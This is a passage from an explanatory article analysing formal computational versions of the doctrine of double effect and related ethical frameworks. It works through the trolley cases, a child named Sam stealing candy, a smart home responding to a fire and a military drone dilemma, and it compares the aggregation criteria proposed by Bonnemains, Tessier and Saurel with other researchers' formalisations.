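
### Intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also include the intention condition. Their logic has an operator I(a, t, φ), which means that agent a intends φ at time t. An action complies with the doctrine only if:

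- the action is not forbidden
- its net utility is above a chosen threshold
- the agent intends at least one good effect
- the agent intends no bad effect
- no bad effect is a means to a good one

They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act this way. They leave it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what could have happened instead.

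They tested the program on a switch case and a pushing case, each with two people in danger and one who could die in their place. Each death had a utility of −1, and the threshold was 0.5. Because the agent believed it ought to save the two people, the program derived that it intended to save them. The two cases differed only in that pushing failed the condition about means. Bonnemains and colleagues therefore lose little by leaving intention out of the trolley cases.

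A more serious limitation of the model by Bonnemains and colleagues is that it cannot distinguish between two agents who do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. The model would give the same verdict for both cars, as it does for the two doctors who give morphine.

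Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that nobody could verify that a complete black box complies with the doctrine, because the only way to check its intentions would be to ask it and trust the answer.

### Small harms as means

A formal version of the doctrine can also produce an absurd verdict from inputs that look harmless. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night. It can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The designers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, because electricity costs money.

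The house was expected to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but the program ruled this out. People needed the lights to see their way out. Because the lights had a negative utility and were a means to safety, they violated the doctrine's condition that no negative consequence may be a means to a positive one. The large benefit made no difference, because an action has to meet every condition.

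The system's developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on, so it would no longer be part of the chain that leads to safety.

The means rule of Bonnemains and colleagues has the same weakness, because it applies to every bad fact, however minor. It would also forbid a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient's life if the modeller listed the loss of the leg as a bad fact that brings about the patient's survival. Separating the harm from the means would not help here, because removing the leg is the treatment.

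The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives amputation as an example of a harm that people are permitted to cause as a means, and connects the doctrine's prohibition with especially grave harms such as killing. A modeller could therefore apply the means rule only to harms above a certain severity. The current model has no measure of severity, although ≲ could provide one if the modeller chose a harm as the limit.

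### Later work

The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) does not aim to be exhaustive and lists only two formal versions of the doctrine: the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues and the 2017 one by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. Both use a description of the situation to derive whether a harm is a means, rather than relying on a relation that the modeller fills in for each dilemma.

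Two of the people who wrote the 2015 program later co-wrote *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), which deals with the ethics of lying. Its program compares deontological ethics, consequentialism and a compromise that allows exceptions to duties, but does not include double effect. It calculates the consequences of a decision twice, once from the agent's beliefs and once from the facts. In the main example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies about where his comrade is hiding, but the comrade happens to be in the place the prisoner names. The prisoner does not foresee that his comrade will die as a result.

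This separation would be useful for double effect, which depends on what an agent foresees. Bonnemains and colleagues cannot make it, because they assume that the agent knows every effect of every decision.

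## Comparing several facts at once: the drone dilemma

In the trolley cases, each decision has one good fact and one bad fact, so comparing two sets of facts only means comparing two facts. Most situations have more facts, and the agent then needs an aggregation criterion, a rule for turning comparisons between single facts into a comparison between sets. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two such criteria, adapted from a 1993 paper on assumption-based reasoning that Saurel co-wrote.

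### EachForOne and OneForEach

Let R be a relation between single facts, either preference or proportionality. The two criteria extend it to sets F and G:

- EachForOne: every fact in F stands in relation R to at least one fact in G. In symbols, ∀f ∈ F, ∃g ∈ G such that f R g.
- OneForEach: for every fact in G, at least one fact in F stands in relation R to it. In symbols, ∀g ∈ G, ∃f ∈ F such that f R g.

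In 2016 Bonnemains and his coauthors called these criteria "democratic" and "elitist". For proportionality, F contains the bad facts and G the good ones. EachForOne therefore requires every harm to be proportional to some benefit, while OneForEach requires every benefit to have some harm proportional to it.

Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sam, who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty, which he thinks is acceptable, but he will also be punished, which is too much for a candy. If he buys it, he will have no money left, but the seller will add a lollipop. If he kills the seller, he will go to jail and never have candy again.

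| Decision | Good facts | Bad facts | Proportional pairs | EachForOne | OneForEach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | candy | guilty, punished | guilty ≲ candy | Fails | Passes |
| Buy | candy, lollipop | no money | no money ≲ candy, no money ≲ lollipop | Passes | Passes |
| Kill the seller | candy | jail, no more candy | None | Fails | Fails |

The seller's death is missing from the bad facts, presumably because the model defines good and bad from the agent's point of view. The modeller can use either criterion or require both.

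### Extra harms and divided facts

Under OneForEach, an additional harm can make a decision proportional, a defect that the authors do not mention. Suppose that Sam would also feel guilty about killing the seller. The bad facts are now {jail, no more candy, guilty} and the only good fact is still candy. OneForEach requires just one bad fact that is proportional to the candy, and guilty ≲ candy already holds, so killing the seller passes. Any trivial harm, such as sticky fingers, would have the same effect.

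A harmless decision can also fail OneForEach. If a neighbour gives Sam a candy and nothing bad follows, the gift fails because there is no bad fact to be proportional to the candy.

Under EachForOne, extra harms can only make a decision harder to justify. But the criterion compares each harm with the benefits separately, so one benefit can justify any number of harms. The verdict therefore depends on how the modeller divides the facts. This follows from the definitions, although neither paper discusses it.

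In the switch case, the single fact f₅ covers all five people on the track. Suppose the modeller instead gives each worker a separate fact, w₁ to w₅. Doing nothing then has the bad facts {w₁°, w₂°, w₃°, w₄°, w₅°} and the good fact {f₁}. Since the model treats all lives as equal, it is natural to assume that one death is proportional to one life saved, so each of the five deaths is proportional to f₁. The criteria give these results:

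- EachForOne: every death is proportional to f₁, so doing nothing passes.
- OneForEach: f₁ is the only good fact and w₁° is proportional to it, so doing nothing passes.

Doing nothing is also neutral by nature and uses no harm as a means. It was unacceptable under the double-effect framework and is now acceptable, even though the situation on the tracks is the same.

The consequentialist verdict on both decisions also becomes undetermined. The agent does not prefer any one worker's life to the life of the person on the side track, so neither criterion ranks five survivors above one. Keeping the five workers together as the single fact f₅ avoids these results, but the model then has no state in which three of them survive.

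### When the criterion makes no difference

Bonnemains and colleagues also apply the criteria to preferences, by adding to the footbridge case the fact *nmurd*, that the agent does not become a murderer. Pushing the man has the good fact f₅, and doing nothing has the good facts *nmurd* and *fat*. The agent prefers *nmurd* to f₅, and f₅ to *fat*. Under EachForOne, {f₅} is better than {*nmurd*, *fat*}, because f₅ is better than *fat*. Under OneForEach, {f₅} is not better, because f₅ is not better than *nmurd*.

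One would expect the choice of criterion to affect the consequentialist verdict, but with two decisions it never does, provided that the agent ranks losses in the reverse order of gains. As before, A and B are the good facts under d₁ and d₂, and their bad facts are B° and A°. If the modeller uses EachForOne, d₁ is better when it meets two conditions:

- Better good: every fact in A is preferable to some fact in B.
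- Lesser evil: every loss in B° is preferable to some loss in A°. Since losses reverse the order of gains, this means that for every fact in B, some fact in A is preferable to it.

The second condition is OneForEach applied to the good facts. If the modeller uses OneForEach throughout, the two conditions swap. Either way, d₁ has to satisfy both criteria.

In the extended footbridge case, neither decision meets this condition, so both are undetermined, even though this agent cares more about not becoming a murderer (*nmurd*) than about the five lives (f₅). If the model left out the man's survival (*fat*), *nmurd* alone would be preferred to f₅ and doing nothing would be acceptable. Adding *fat* makes doing nothing undetermined, although the man's survival is a further reason not to push him.

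### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues designed their own dilemma to have several facts on one side. In a war, a drone's goal is to destroy an automated missile launcher. Intelligence reports that the launcher is set to target a highly strategic ammunition factory belonging to the drone's side. Before the drone can destroy it, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians.

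The drone can put itself in the missile's path. This protects the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher will then probably attack the factory. It can instead carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile hit the shed and harm people.

The model has four facts:

| Fact | Good value | Bad value | Initial state | After interposing | After pursuing the goal |
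|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | h: safe | h°: harmed | h | h | h° |
| Drone | d: undamaged | d°: destroyed | d | d° | d |
| Goal | o: reached | o°: not reached | o° | o° | o |
| Factory | s: undamaged | s°: threatened | s | s° | s |

A factory can be undamaged and under threat at once, so the values for the factory are not true opposites. Both apply at the start, when the launcher is already set to target the factory.

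Interposing has the good fact {h} and the bad facts {d°, o°, s°}. Pursuing the goal has the good facts {d, o, s} and the bad fact {h°}.

**Consequentialist.** The agent does not know how many civilians are in danger or what the factory is worth, so the authors consider two versions. In the first, the agent cannot compare people with goods, and both decisions are undetermined. In the second, the authors rank the field of human lives above the field of goods, so the agent prefers h to each of d, o and s, and prefers each of d°, o° and s° to h°. Interposing is then acceptable and pursuing the goal is unacceptable under either criterion.

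**Deontological.** The authors assume that both decisions are good by nature, so both are acceptable.

**Double effect.** Both decisions satisfy the deontological rule. The authors state that the drone's destruction brings about the people's safety (d° ⊢ Fh), so interposing breaks the means rule. The closeness objection applies here too. Pursuing the goal satisfies the means rule, because the harm to the civilians does nothing to protect the factory.

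For the proportionality rule, the authors assume that d°, o° and s° are each proportional to h, and that h° is proportional to s but not to d. Interposing satisfies both criteria, EachForOne and OneForEach. Pursuing the goal satisfies EachForOne because its only bad fact, h°, is proportional to s, but it fails OneForEach because no bad fact is proportional to d.

| Decision | Consequentialist, with fields | Deontological | Double effect, EachForOne | Double effect, OneForEach |
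|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpose | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Pursue the goal | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

With EachForOne, double effect gives the opposite advice to consequentialism. With OneForEach, it leaves the drone with no acceptable decision.

Oddly, pursuing the goal fails OneForEach because the drone survives. If a safe factory were the only good fact, the decision would pass, because h° ≲ s. But OneForEach requires a proportional harm for every good fact, and harming people is not proportional to saving a drone. The drone's survival therefore counts against the decision, even though it is only an incidental benefit.

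### Two rankings of the same facts

The double-effect verdict also depends on an assumption that is in tension with the consequentialist one. In the preference relation, the agent would rather have the factory threatened than the people harmed. In the proportionality relation, h° ≲ s means that harm to people is less important than a safe factory, or about as important. Bonnemains and colleagues make both assumptions in the same example without commenting on the tension.

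The two do not strictly contradict each other, because no definition connects preference with proportionality. The phrase "about as important" also allows people to matter slightly more. But the ranking of fields puts people first however small the harm, and a designer who believed that would probably reject h° ≲ s. Pursuing the goal would then fail both criteria, so double effect would forbid both of the drone's options whichever criterion the modeller chose.

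A modeller could connect the relations by adding the rule that a harm is not proportional to a benefit if the agent would rather lose the benefit than suffer the harm. This would fit the authors' assumptions about the trolley cases but exclude h° ≲ s.

There may still be a good reason for the assumption. Bonnemains and his coauthors note that the laws of war use double effect, and a military designer might accept some harm to civilians for an important enough target. But such a designer would not rank every fact about people above every fact about goods.

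### Self-sacrifice

The means rule forbids the drone to save people by letting the missile destroy it. Bonnemains and colleagues find this hard to accept. The doctrine forbids sacrificing oneself, but they ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. This is one of their reasons for consulting several ethical frameworks instead of one.

Another response is to change the doctrine. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe an extended version, DDE\*, which they had formalised with Rikhiya Ghosh in a book chapter. DDE\* keeps the earlier conditions on permissibility, net benefit and intention, but makes an exception to the ban on harmful means when the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself.

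The exception might not cover the drone. The drone's destruction is the only bad fact that serves as a means, but interposing also leaves the factory under threat, and that harm falls on others. If the exception requires all the bad effects to fall on the agent, the drone is still forbidden to interpose. It is permitted to do so if only the harms used as means must fall on the agent. This second reading seems closer to the exception's purpose, since a soldier who shields a stranger also leaves other duties undone.

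To include the exception, the model would need a revised means rule and a way to record whom a fact harms. At present, it assigns the drone's destruction to the field of goods without recording whom that harms. The agent would also have to recognise itself as the one harmed. Govindarajulu and colleagues treat this recognition as a special kind of belief, because an agent can believe that a certain drone will be destroyed without realising that it is that drone. They sketch a proof procedure for a simplified logic that does not yet include such beliefs.

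### Where the subjective choices enter

The verdicts depend on many assumptions, so a critic could call the procedure arbitrary. Bonnemains and colleagues accept that it is subjective, but argue that writing the concepts formally helps people find exactly where subjective choices are made.

Bonnemains and his co-authors trace these choices back to the data. People choose and calibrate the sensors, decide how to interpret the readings, and tend to collect information that confirms what they were looking for. The modeller then selects facts, rankings and labels. The researchers add that their versions of the ethical theories are their own interpretations, that a different aggregation criterion can change the result, and that some of these choices may reflect the habits of a particular society.

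The reply works well for assumptions that are each written on a separate line. For example, an operator who thinks no factory is worth harming civilians can find h° ≲ s, delete it and see which verdicts change.

Checking a model's assumptions works less well for choices built into its vocabulary. One version of the switch case has a single fact for the five workers, and another has five facts. A reader could agree with every assumption in both versions, yet doing nothing is unacceptable in the first and acceptable in the second. The moral difference comes from how the modeller counted the facts, which neither version lists as a moral choice.

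### Dilemmas as tests and as starting points

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) raises a different objection, that researchers misuse dilemmas when they use them to validate moral machines. In machine learning, a benchmark combines a dataset with a measure of performance, such as the share of images a program classifies correctly. A moral dilemma, by design, has no correct answer. Philosophers change its details until people's intuitions change, then look for a principle to explain the difference. The result is conditional. If you think it is permissible to move the switch but not to push the man, a certain principle may explain why.

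LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points about whom a self-driving car should spare. A program that reproduces the players' choices matches the average player, but this does not show that its choices are ethical. LaCroix calls confusing the two a category mistake, and warns that this mistake could become an accepted standard in a for-profit industry.

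When discussing benchmarks, LaCroix cites the 2018 article as saying that classic dilemmas are a legitimate "starting point" for designing automated ethical judgement. LaCroix's criticism does not fit that article very well, because Bonnemains and colleagues use no dataset or score and say that the dilemmas have no truly right answer. They also criticise the Moral Machine website for sorting people into categories such as old or athletic, which they think biases visitors' choices. They use their own dilemmas mainly to show where ethical theories disagree, which is close to what LaCroix thinks dilemmas are for.

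Part of the objection may still apply. The authors report that they used various dilemmas to design and refine the frameworks, but they do not explain what counted as an improvement. If they changed a definition because its verdict seemed morally wrong, they were using the dilemma as a test after all.

A dilemma can legitimately serve as a more modest test of whether a formal version of a theory gives the verdict that the theory implies, even if nobody knows whether the theory is true. LaCroix similarly accepts that dilemmas could validate a machine if philosophers had already settled on the correct theory. The double-effect framework does poorly on the modest test because it rejects doing nothing in the footbridge dilemma.

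Famous dilemmas are also a risky place to start because they are so simple. When there is only one fact on each side, EachForOne and OneForEach always agree, so the trolley cases could not have exposed the problems with either criterion. Sam's candy and the drone are more useful for finding those problems, and a designer would learn even more from ordinary cases with many small benefits and harms.

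### Follow-up at ONERA

The verdicts on the drone would not help an operator much without an explanation. In its thesis proposal for 2019, ONERA considered justifications especially necessary when ethical frameworks disagree about a decision or when one framework gives several decisions the same verdict. Both situations occur in the drone dilemma, where the frameworks disagree about each option and the deontological framework accepts both options.

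Tessier and Saurel were to supervise the thesis. The student would also look for further ethical viewpoints to add to the model and study how programs generate arguments. Experiments would then test the ideas on people acting as robot operators. These could be revealing for OneForEach, because an operator might well be baffled by an accurate justification for rejecting the attack on the launcher. The justification would have to include the claim that harming people is not proportional to keeping the drone intact.

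Bonnemains defended his doctoral thesis, *Formal ethical reasoning and dilemma identification in a human-artificial agent system*, on 11 December 2019, according to the list of defences from ISAE-SUPAERO (2019), an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse. Tessier and Saurel supervised it. The title includes dilemma identification, a problem the three had set aside in their 2018 article.
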